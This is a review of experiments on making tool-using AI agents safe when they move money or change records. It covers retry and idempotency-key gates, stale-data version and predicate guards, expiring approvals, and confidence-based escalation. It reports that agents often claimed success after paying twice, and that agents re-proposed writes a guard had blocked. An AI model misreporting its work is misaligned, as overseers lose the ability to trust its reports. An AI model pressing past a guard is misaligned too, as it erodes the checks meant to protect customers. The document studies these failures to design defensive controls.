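Checking works if the first request has finished or failed by the time the agent looks. Li, whose proof covers requests that arrive late, also measured how often agents make this mistake. The test environment, Limbo, simulates six services for tasks such as sending emails, opening support tickets and deploying software. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models in September 2026, and nearly all the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once.

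When a write had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes. When the write took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes because they checked too early, found nothing and sent it again. The duplication rate with this delay was 25% for GPT-6 Astra, 46% for GPT-6 Sol, 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's lead is real, but its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for its rate runs from 13% to 42%.

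Li then tested two remedies on four of the models. A guard outside the model checked before any repeat and attached an idempotency key wherever the service accepted one. Separately, Li changed the services so that every write that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. These are the shares of episodes with a duplicate:

| What happened to the write | Agent alone | With the guard | With keys accepted everywhere | With both |
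|---|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeded but the reply was lost | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| It took effect 90 seconds late | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The guard prevented every duplicate after a lost reply but none caused by late writes, because most of the original services didn't accept keys. In the last row, the agent receives a normal success message and has no reason to check anything, so only a key sent with the first request can help.

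Keys failed only when an agent omitted the key from the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the end. The 432 late-write cases where the agent reused the original key produced no duplicates. If the control layer assigns the key, the agent cannot make either mistake.

Waiting before checking is a good substitute only when the maximum delay is short and known. With the fixed 90-second delay, a two-minute wait produced the right result, with no duplicates, in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait did so in 84% of episodes, which took 50 minutes on average across all episodes. The guard and keys together reached 94% in a minute and a half.

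In Limbo, automatic retries of the kind that many software libraries make by default cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%, which is a strong reason to turn them off for writes that are unsafe to repeat. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the shop can't count on its agents to notice duplicates. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the writes they could check and 13% of those they couldn't, for which they usually asked the human operator. The simulated operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes, which few support teams could match.

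### Choosing the right key

Models can also choose badly when a valid key is available. Liu and colleagues used RetryBench to test 1,728 separate decisions about timeouts in October 2026, on four software tasks such as opening a bug report or publishing a release. In one study, the instructions gave the model the original key and explained that reusing it was safe. Some versions also mentioned a second key, which would not prevent a duplicate. The table gives the number of times, out of 40, that GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely with the original key:

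| Description of the second key | Safe retries |
|---|---|
| No second key | 40 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 |

With the "candidate recovery key", Luna used the wrong key 11 times and left the task unfinished 19 times. Three new wordings of each description produced a similar gap, with 27 safe retries out of 120 when the description called the key a recovery key and 113 out of 120 when the wording was neutral. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 40 out of 40 with every description Liu and colleagues gave them.

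Even the order of the options affected the models' choices when there was no key and the instructions were vague about how reliable the lookup was. Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of actions. Liu and colleagues can't explain the effect, and most of it came from two of the four tasks.

A model can score perfectly on single decisions and still be careless over a whole task. In another RetryBench test without a key, Sol declined to retry in all 128 decisions, yet it duplicated 65% of late writes in Limbo, where it could make up to 40 tool calls. The tasks and settings differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it resembles the gap Lin and colleagues found between judging an action and carrying out a task. It is another reason to put the retry rule in code.

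### Scoring agents under a call limit

An agent that may call tools without limit can hide poor judgment behind persistence. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, score agents by how much they achieve within a given number of calls. For a limit of *k* calls,

*S*(*k*) = (tasks completed using at most *k* calls) / (all tasks).

Suppose one refund agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, always within four calls. Another completes 50 within four calls and 30 more within 16. The first is better with a limit of four (0.60 against 0.50), and the second is better with a limit of 16 (0.80 against 0.60). Sigdel and Baral calculate the score at limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32, and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

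Their own results are little help in deciding where to set a limit. They tested three programs that follow fixed rules instead of using a language model, on 1,000 of the benchmark's 6,800 tasks. All three scored 0.25 at every limit. The average run used about three calls, so limits of four or more made no difference. Each program completed about half the tasks with timeouts or changed tool formats, and none of the tasks with rate limits or authorisation faults.

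The formula would still be useful to a shop testing its own agents if it gave a refund agent credit only when the agent paid the right amount once and stayed within the limit. As written, it counts a task as complete even if the agent paid the customer twice, unless the completion test checks for duplicates.

### What this means for health and retry gates

The experiments support a retry gate that creates one idempotency key for each refund, attaches it to every attempt, and holds any timed-out write that has no key. They provide much less evidence about how many retries to allow, because none of them compared different retry limits for the same agent on the same faults. Babu and Agrawal's test of recovery budgets made that comparison, but only with tools that were safe to call again.

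The evidence for circuit breakers is weaker still, because none of these seven studies tested one. In MCP-Injector, half the runs with faults had at most two tool calls, too few for a breaker to act on. These experiments also ran each agent on its own, so they couldn't test a record shared between agents.

Simulated faults also can't show whether retry limits protect a struggling service. A simulated tool fails on a schedule, or with a fixed probability, however many requests it receives, so retries can't overload it. The case for a shared retry budget still rests on calculations of how much load retries add and on experience with web services.

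The largest gap in the evidence is how often each fault happens. Li's figure of 56% applies only to writes that arrive late, and the researchers chose how many writes would arrive late. Suppose that half of all timed-out writes succeeded but their replies were lost, and 1% took effect late. At the rates for the strongest models, lost replies would lead to duplicates in 0.25% of timeouts (0.5 × 0.5%) and late writes in 0.56% (0.01 × 56%). Late writes would cause more than twice as many duplicates as lost replies, despite being one-fiftieth as common.

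A shop can find its own rates of lost replies and late writes by comparing its log of timed-out refunds with the payments company's records a day later. The records would show which refunds went through and when, so the shop could tell the two apart and see how long the delays last.

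## Experiments with data that changed before the call

A refund can be wrong even when every service works, because the order may change after the agent reads it. Suppose the agent reads the order at 2:00, sees that a manager has approved a $180 refund, and sends the refund at 2:05. If the manager withdrew the approval at 2:03, the shop pays a refund that is no longer approved.

The check-use gap is the time between reading data and acting on them. If the data change during that gap, the result can be a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. In ordinary software the gap may last less than a millisecond. An agent's gap usually lasts seconds because the model has to read one result before it writes the next call, and waiting for human approval can extend it to hours.

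### How common the gap is, and how to shorten it

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench from 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. They went through the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and judged that 56 could go wrong if data changed between the call that read it and a later call that relied on it. This count doesn't measure how often the data would really change.

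They then tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of plans with a gap fell only from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the calls.** Software watched for pairs of calls that a model had labelled as risky from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
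- **Fusing two tools into one.** The agent made one call instead of two, so the model did no thinking in between. In the messaging tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

All three together reduced the share of runs with a gap from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a difference of about three runs, which could easily be due to chance.

The shorter gap is the more useful result. With all three measures in place, it fell by 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, so if changes arrive at random, about one-twentieth as many will fall within it. But fusing two calls works only when the second doesn't depend on the model's judgment of the first. It wouldn't work for a refund, for example, because the agent has to read the order before deciding whether one is due.

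Agents that operate web pages have the same problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them and found that all ten failed on at least one kind of page change. Adding a check just before each action cut the time between the agent's last look at the page and its action from seconds to about a tenth of a second.

### Four ways to measure freshness

Even a short gap can contain a change, so the gate needs a way to detect one. There are four common measures:

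- **Age.** The gate compares the time since the read with a limit, such as ten minutes.
- **A global change counter.** The database adds one to a single counter whenever anyone changes anything. The gate blocks the call if the counter has moved since the read.
- **The record's version.** Each record has its own counter, which a version guard uses to detect changes.
- **A predicate.** An engineer writes down the facts that make the call safe, for example that the approval is valid, the item has come back and nobody has refunded it yet. A predicate guard blocks the call if any of these is no longer true.

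Suppose the agent read the order two minutes ago, at version 17. Here is what each gate does after three different changes:

| Gate | An auditor updates the order's audit date | The manager revokes the approval | Someone edits another customer's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute age limit | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Global counter | Block | Block | Block |
| Version guard | Block | Block | Allow |
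| Predicate guard | Allow | Block | Allow |

Only the predicate guard is right in all three columns, if the engineer listed the right facts. The age limit can't detect any change. After 11 minutes it would block all three calls, as well as a refund on an order that nobody had touched. It is useful mainly when a service offers no version number and a fresh read is slow or expensive.

To close the gap completely, the database has to compare and write in a single operation. For example, the software can send an update that marks the order as refunded only if the approval is valid and no refund exists. If either condition is false, the database changes nothing. A program that reads the order, checks the approval and then sends a separate write still leaves a small gap between the check and the write.

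### ShiftGuard's matched changes

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called ShiftGuard to compare these guards. It has sixteen operations from job scheduling, data pipelines, storage and access control, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting an approved role. Each operation comes with matched harmful and harmless changes. For example, when an agent is about to release a data snapshot, the snapshot may fail validation (harmful) or receive an audit update (harmless). Either change moves its version from 17 to 18.

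Three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) produced 3,456 proposals. Zheng and colleagues saved the proposals and replayed each one under every guard, so any difference in the results came from the guards and not from variation in the models' output.

They also ran the sixteen operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Here a script made the correct proposal, and in most trials a second program made its change exactly inside the check-use gap. Each method faced 3,520 trials, of which 1,600 had a harmful change, 1,600 had a harmless one and 320 had none:

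| Method | Harmless changes blocked | Harmful changes that led to an unsafe write | Trials with a correct final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write with no check | 0% | 100% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 0% | 100% | 54.5% |
| Global counter | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check was unsafe in every trial with a harmful change, or 45.5% of all trials. It did no better than having no check because the second program always made its change just after the check. The predicate guard's 74.4% includes trials in which it correctly blocked the agent and the second program had already done the work. The three guards ranked in the same order when the models' own proposals were replayed.

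The 80% false-block rate depends on how the researchers built the test. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 altered the record itself, and the version guard blocked the call every time. The other 320 only added a note elsewhere, and the guard blocked none of those calls. A shop whose orders rarely change between the read and the refund would see far fewer false blocks.

A second set of PostgreSQL runs left the timing to chance. Writing with no check was unsafe in 66.0% of attempts when sixteen programs each made 20 changes a second, 10% of the changes were harmless, and the agent wrote 0.3 seconds after reading. The separate check reread the record just before writing, so it was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts in any of these runs. The three guards allowed no unsafe writes. When 70% of the changes were harmless, the predicate guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard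 33.5% and the global counter 3.5%.

A late reread is therefore a reasonable fallback for a team whose software can't make conditional writes. It is not enough when a single race could do serious damage, as in the large cloud outage of 2025 that began with a stale check, or when an attacker can choose when the data changes. It was also slower in the forced races, where the median separate check took 0.30 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the predicate-guarded write.

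### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The predicate guard's perfect score covers only the conditions in its predicates. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that they had deliberately left out, with 20 trials of each. The predicate guard let through every one:

| Operation | What changed after the read | Version guard |
|---|---|---|
| Grant a role | The approval expired | Blocked |
| Release a data snapshot | Someone released a newer one | Blocked |
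| Replace a leaked credential | Another replacement began | Blocked |
| Delete an unused file | Another job started using it | Let through |
| Add workers to a job | The shared quota ran out | Let through |

The version guard stopped the first three because those changes modified the record it was monitoring. It missed the last two because the database stored them in other tables.

The version guard has an advantage when an engineer forgets a condition, because it often catches the change anyway, while the predicate guard allows a refund it should block. A shop could get most of the benefits of both guards by blocking on any change to the order except in fields it has listed as harmless, such as the audit date. If it forgot to list a harmless field, a change to that field would lead to one more read of the order. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this combination, and it wouldn't catch changes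 to facts stored outside the order.

Incomplete predicates also failed predictably. Without the permissions clause, the guard let through every forced permission change. A version that read permissions from an out-of-date copy failed just as often, so the source of the facts matters as well as which facts the guard checks.

An extra clause is not enough when a check depends on facts in other tables. For the file deletion, Zheng and colleagues added a condition that no job was using the file. This stopped all 100 deletions when the other job had already saved its claim. When the job was saving its claim at the same moment as the deletion, all 100 deletions went through because the database checked a view of the data from before the claim. The researchers fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else, which stopped all 100 deletions and raised the median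 time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The fix fails if any program that can claim the file skips the lock. Shared spending limits have the same problem, since two refunds can each fit within a limit but exceed it together.

### What the guard should not take from the model

Some tools require the caller to supply the version number it read, so the model has to copy that number correctly. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. For example, if it read version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change then moved the record to version 18, the numbers matched and the write went through.

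When the guard used the version numbers supplied by the models, 4.9% of the replayed decisions ended in an unsafe write. All of these came from Phi-4-mini, which made unsafe writes in 14.7% of its decisions. In a separate test, Llama-3.2-3B had a similar rate of 14.8%. When the software kept the version number from the read itself, no model made an unsafe write. Stronger models probably copy numbers more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on them because the control layer can store the number with almost no overhead.

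The models' stated confidence didn't reveal stale data either. Across six models, including Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most proposals had confidence in the top tenth of the scale, which left little variation for telling stale data from fresh. A larger model is unlikely to solve this, because no model can detect a change that happens after its last read.

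A guard can also affect what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different notices after a block, in 1,839 cases where trying again could not be safe:

| What the agent received | Proposed the unsafe write again |
|---|---|
| "Version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| "Version changed", with the current record | 26.6% |
| "A condition failed", with the current record | 5.2% |
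| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

Current data and a clear reason each helped a lot. A predicate guard can supply the reason automatically because it evaluates each condition separately, whereas a version guard detects only that something changed. Even the best notice didn't stop every new attempt, so the guard still has to check each one.

### Approvals that expire during the wait

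An approval can become wrong before the software acts on it. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured this in *Approved Too Late*, using five simulated systems that keep adjusting themselves, including a sensor network, an online marketplace and a program that assigns jobs to servers. They used a fixed rule to approve each action based on the system's current state, then applied the same rule to the same action eight simulation steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals no longer held, depending on the system.

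Their remedy gives each approval its own lifetime:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit / recent average change per step.

Suppose the rule permits packet loss of up to 10%, the current loss is 4%, and it has been changing by about one percentage point per step. The approval then lasts six steps, so the gate rejects it at step eight. With this gate, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

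A fixed time limit did worse in the sensor network, the only system where the researchers compared rewards. The average reward was −960 both without a gate and with the adjustable lifetime, but −1,200 with a fixed limit, which also rejected approvals that were still good. A shorter limit might not have prevented many errors either, because in the sensor network and one other system, the rule's result had already changed for nearly half of all proposed actions after a single step, and the share hardly rose after that.

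The fixed rule took the place of a human or AI approver, so these figures exclude mistakes in the original approval. Shraga and colleagues separately tested four language models as approvers for the sensor network. Eight steps later, 11.5% to 36.8% of the models' approvals were invalid, though some had been wrong from the start.

The adjustable lifetime suits quantities that change gradually, such as remaining stock. But a customer can cancel an active order at any moment, with no trend to predict it. If a refund has waited for a manager, the order therefore still needs to be rechecked.

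This matters when the wait is long. If 2% of orders change in any 50-minute period in a way that makes the refund wrong, about 18 of every 100 refunds that managers correctly approved would be wrong if the shop paid them eight hours later (1 − 0.98^9.6 ≈ 18%).

Several published designs recheck approved calls, but they check different things. In *Right to History* (2026), an action goes back through the checks after a person approves it, because permissions may have changed during the hold. The shop can also set a deadline after which an unanswered request counts as refused. In *HGC*, the host rechecks the approval and the authority behind it immediately before sending, and each permission covers at most one send. *Beyond Approved Actions* ties an approval to the state of the task. If someone approves an invoice and the shop then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment.

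*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) ties the approval to the exact content, the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the approval policy. This would stop an agent from getting approval for a $180 refund and sending $280. But the final check uses the policy version from the start of the process and doesn't require rereading the evidence. If the customer cancelled the order during the wait, this check alone would not stop the refund. The evidence for the design also comes only from reconstructing approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance.

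### Which changes should cancel an approval

If every change to an order cancels the approval, managers will have to approve the same refund again because someone updated an audit date. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, address this with a system called ATR. It records the conditions that justify a pending action and, after a change, rechecks only the conditions that the change could affect. Their main example is an £80 refund for a defective item, which waits for approval under a limit of £100:

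| Change during the wait | Result |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and keep the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keep the refund |
| Someone corrects the record to show no defect | The agent reconsiders |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block |
| Another worker pays the refund | Block |

Lyu and colleagues ran 15 such cases, from refunds, cloud repairs and purchasing, 210,000 times in total. A version check made the agent replan after all 84,000 changes that left the action safe. ATR let all of these actions go ahead and released no unsafe ones. But the researchers used the same business rules to set ATR's conditions and to grade its decisions, so the perfect score shows that the software follows its rules, not that a business would write the right ones. When they randomly removed 5% of the recorded links between a critical fact and the action, 5.05% of the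 unsafe actions got through.

The final write can also miss a change to a fact held in another system. In one test, the refund policy changed after ATR's check, and all 100 refunds went through because the write compared only the order's version. When the write also compared the policy's version, it rejected all 100. ShiftGuard reported a similar result for software that checked permission in a separate service and then wrote to the database. Whenever the test forced a revocation between the two steps, the write still went through.

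A shop that uses an outside payments company always has this problem, because the payments company can't check the shop's order before it moves the money. Lyu and colleagues mention one solution, a reservation. The control layer first marks the order "refund pending" in a single conditional write that succeeds only if the approval is valid, the limit allows the refund and nobody has already paid the refund. It then sends the payment. Until the payment finishes, all other software must not cancel the order, revoke the approval or issue another refund. If the payment times out, the order stays reserved while staff investigate. The policy limit needs the same protection if it can change during the payment.

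### Whether models notice that time has passed

A gate would be less necessary if agents reread old data without prompting. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether they do, using conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from published regulations, which rarely change, to share prices, which change in seconds. Each conversation came in three versions, with a short, medium or long pause before the user's last question. People judged whether the assistant should look up the information again or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

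The experiment tested 18 models, with scoring set so that guessing would earn 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. The timestamps led most models to call tools more often in general, including when people thought it unnecessary. A reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but few of the others. Small open models improved greatly when trained on the human judgments.

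Those models are now old, and newer ones fail differently. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a conversation contained a booking for an appointment and notes on how to prepare. The user returned to it 30 or 120 days after the appointment date and asked how to spend the evening. When the question didn't mention the date, the four models with visible reasoning looked up the date 94% of the time.

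These models often failed to use what they found. Su and colleagues examined 346 answers in which the models had the current date. In 342, the reasoning included the fact that the appointment had passed, but 116 of those answers treated it as upcoming, for instance by telling the user to prepare for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 58 of 87 answers and Qwen3.5-397B in 53 of 88. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did, so the problem may be fading in at least some models.

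The models were much less likely to treat a past appointment as upcoming when told that it had passed than when given the current date. In matched cases across all five models tested, putting the current date in the question reduced the number of answers with this error from 71 to 28 of 118. Stating outright that the appointment had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 of 123. However, about half of the answers given this statement used wording associated with a completed appointment, although the record didn't show whether the user had attended.

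These tests measured lookups and advice, not payments, but they suggest an easy improvement for a refund agent. The control layer can calculate that an approval expired three hours ago and give the agent that result instead of two timestamps to compare. It should also list what remains unknown, such as whether another worker has already paid the refund.

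## Experiments with agents' confidence scores

A confidence threshold is useful only if right refunds usually score higher than wrong ones. There are five common ways to get a score:

| Method | How it works | Extra model calls per score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The agent writes a number next to its proposed call | None, or one if a separate request asks for it |
| Token probabilities | Software reads how strongly the model favoured the words it wrote | None |
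| Agreement between samples | The model answers the same question several times, and software counts the matching answers | Nine for ten samples |
| Separate verifier | Another model examines the proposal | At least one |
| Trained predictor | A program, or the agent itself, learns from past successes and failures | Almost none after training |

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) classified 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of the agent's work. They point out that sampling takes more model responses as tasks get longer. For example, ten samples at each of 20 steps take 200 responses instead of 20. Deciding whether two tool calls match is also hard, because two different database queries can return the same records. Nobody can rerun a whole refund task ten times to see how often it succeeds if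 each run would pay the customer.

Token probabilities take little computation to obtain, but many commercial models don't provide them. Their usefulness also depends on which words the software scores. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) scored 2,411 steps that the model Qwen3-80B took in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. GPT-5.2 judged whether each step was sensible. A score based on the words of the action had an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same score computed on the reasoning before the action had an AUROC of 0.60.

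Liu and Du (2026) compared token probabilities with percentages stated by the same model in *LoMASA*, an assistant for preparing price quotes. They posed each decision as a multiple-choice question, so the probability of a single token gave the confidence in each option. The token probabilities were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.016, compared with 0.125 for the stated percentages. A refund gate could use the same method by asking the model a yes-or-no question about whether the refund should go out and reading the probability of each answer.

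### Confidence in a call and confidence in the result

Lin, Lan and colleagues separate an agent's confidence that a call is warranted from its confidence in the final answer, because an agent can be sure that it should look up the order and still be unsure whether the customer is owed anything. Each kind of confidence needs its own threshold and record of past results, since a needless lookup wastes a few seconds while a wrong final answer may cost $200.

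They credit *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) with showing that the two can be wrong in opposite directions, but the paper measured how different tools affect a small model's confidence in its wrong answers. Training Qwen2.5-3B to use web search raised its average confidence in wrong answers to one set of factual questions from 88% to 95%. Training it to run code lowered the figure on one set of maths problems from 97% to 89%, which is still far too high for answers that were all wrong. A refund agent that has read more documents may therefore state a higher percentage without being more reliable.

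Lin, Lan and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence for separating confidence in an action from confidence in the whole task. They had Qwen3.5-9B give a percentage for each at every step in ALFWorld. In the last ten of the 50 permitted steps, its confidence in the action was on average 31 percentage points too low, while its confidence in the task was 42 points too high. A correction fitted to one score would make the other worse.

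### Which scores separated success from failure

The same researchers tested whether an agent's forecast of its own success was any use during a task. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 300 questions by searching articles, in at most six steps. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B attempted the longer ALFWorld tasks. For comparison, the researchers fitted a predictor that knew only how many steps the agent had taken. These are the AUROCs over all steps for three of the models:

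| Model and task | Stated forecast | Step confidences multiplied together | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The step number did well on household tasks because successful runs finished early and failing ones used up their steps. Llama's 0.29 means its forecasts were usually higher in runs that failed, so a gate that used them would have done worse than one that didn't. Gemini's runs were short and similar in length, so the step number did no better than chance (0.50), and Gemini's forecasts ranked the runs significantly better.

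All four models became more overconfident as runs went on. Gemini's forecasts were about 25 points too high early in its runs and 61 points too high late in them, although the late figure comes from only 13 steps.

Recalibration corrected the average forecast but did not make the scores useful. For Llama, it cut the calibration error almost to zero by replacing nearly every forecast with about 11%, the average success rate across steps. The corrected forecasts had an AUROC of 0.50, which means they distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

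Confidence scores for individual actions also failed to flag the first mistake. In ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first mistake came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models gave that action an average confidence of about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these runs the agent got back to where it had been, but at most one in ten succeeded, because the detour had used up too many steps.

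### Early warnings in long tasks

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested early warnings on five larger open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The agents answered hard research questions with up to 80 tool calls each. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 once the agent had given its final answer. Halfway through, no score averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining stated confidence with token-based scores didn't help.

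A confidence threshold applied halfway through the task was almost useless. Treating confidence below 90% as a warning caught 96% of the runs that later failed, but only 64% of the warnings were correct. Flagging every run would have been correct 62% of the time. At the end of the task, the same threshold caught 76% of failures, and 88% of its warnings were correct.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change, and the average was 8.5. If an agent is 65% confident in a search and then abandons it, that score has little bearing on the final answer. The pattern held among questions of similar difficulty. For one model, confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last change and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it.

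In the main tests, the agents rated their confidence in the call, meaning the chance that the next search would find something relevant. Two other versions asked for the chance that the final answer would be correct. Both showed the same late rise, but the researchers tried them with only one model and two sets of questions.

Early confidence was more useful on command-line tasks, where the AUROC halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent can drop a line of research without consequences, whereas changes to files constrain what it can do next. If so, early confidence might also be useful for refunds, which change records. But the explanation is incomplete, because actions in ALFWorld also change the simulated household and the forecasts there were poor. The ALFWorld models were also much smaller.

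On the research questions, an outside monitor gave better early warnings than the agent's stated confidence. GLM-5.1 monitored runs by GLM-4.7 for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was better, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor.

The researchers recommend waiting for the final answer and starting again if the agent's confidence in it is low. In their tests, this produced more correct answers for the same number of steps than stopping to rethink partway through. A refund agent can use this method only before it sends the refund.

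### Training an agent to predict its own failure

These results come from models as released. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give better forecasts. At each step the agent stated a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Once the outcome of the attempt was known, the confidence part of the reward for each step was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns 0.43.

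Hathidara first trained on recorded attempts at three kinds of task and tested the agent on others. The last two columns compare the most confident 10% of steps with the average step, by how often the attempt they belonged to succeeded:

| Task | AUROC before | AUROC after | Success among most confident steps, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.55 × average | 4.33 × average |
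| TextWorld (text games) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.57 × average | 4.35 × average |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 1.11 × average | 4.35 × average |

The multiples are large partly because the agent usually failed. No success rate can exceed 100%, so a multiple of 4.35 requires an average of 23% or less. For a refund agent that is right 95% of the time, the highest possible multiple is 1.05.

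A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 on the three tasks, beating the trained agent on the first two. But training did add information beyond step number and length. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained agent's scores still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's were close to 0.5.

Training the agent during live ALFWorld tasks cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. Its AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format. Most of the improvement came from recognising tasks it was likely to fail. The agent remained much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

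This partly reconciles Hathidara's results with those of Li, Yu and colleagues. An agent can learn early on that a task is hard without being able to predict which of its attempts will work. A shop could therefore use an early score to send a muddled case to a support worker, but it should score a refund when the agent proposes it. By then the agent has settled on an answer, as in the end-of-task tests where confidence scores worked well. None of these experiments tested refunds, though, so a shop would need to test this approach on its own cases.

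### Escalation compared with the cost-optimal rule

A team could let the agent decide when to ask for help, instead of reading a score and applying a threshold in code. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice, using records of human decisions such as loan approvals. Each model predicted the human's decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt usually included a simple prediction rule's accuracy on similar cases, so the researchers could find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

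That implied threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two other models, the fitted line stayed above half even at 100% accuracy. These prompts gave no costs, so there was no single right threshold. Still, switching between two models from the same family could greatly change the number of escalations. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the models' behaviour implied overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

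The researchers then made a wrong action four times as costly as an escalation, which puts the best threshold at 75%. The table shows how often two models made the cheaper choice:

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples did far better. It made the cheaper choice in every test case except one tie, including on a type of decision absent from the training. The examples taught it to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of escalating. When the prompt omitted the figure, the model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%.

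Code can do that multiplication without any training, but a reliable probability is hard to get. It therefore makes more sense for the model to supply the score and the control layer to do the comparison.

### A gate with thresholds set by costs

Derner's robot gate, CATWAY, works this way, using ten sampled answers and the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky an instruction is. The tests, run in November 2026, used written instructions and no physical robots. They covered small models from three families (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step.

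Derner fitted the CATWAY gate to 432 labelled household instructions and tested it on 441 others. Its mean loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three alternatives: asking the model what to do, asking it with the losses stated, and letting the agent act without a gate. CATWAY's loss was significantly lower in all 18 comparisons.

The advantage was less consistent on other sets of instructions. With the gate unchanged, CATWAY's cost was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons on instructions for two new kinds of robot, and in 10 of 18 on another research group's smart-home instructions. It was never significantly higher.

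CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. Even if these cases were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, at 95% confidence. The result is good evidence that the gate stops most unsafe instructions, but not enough to rely on if a single failure would be a disaster.

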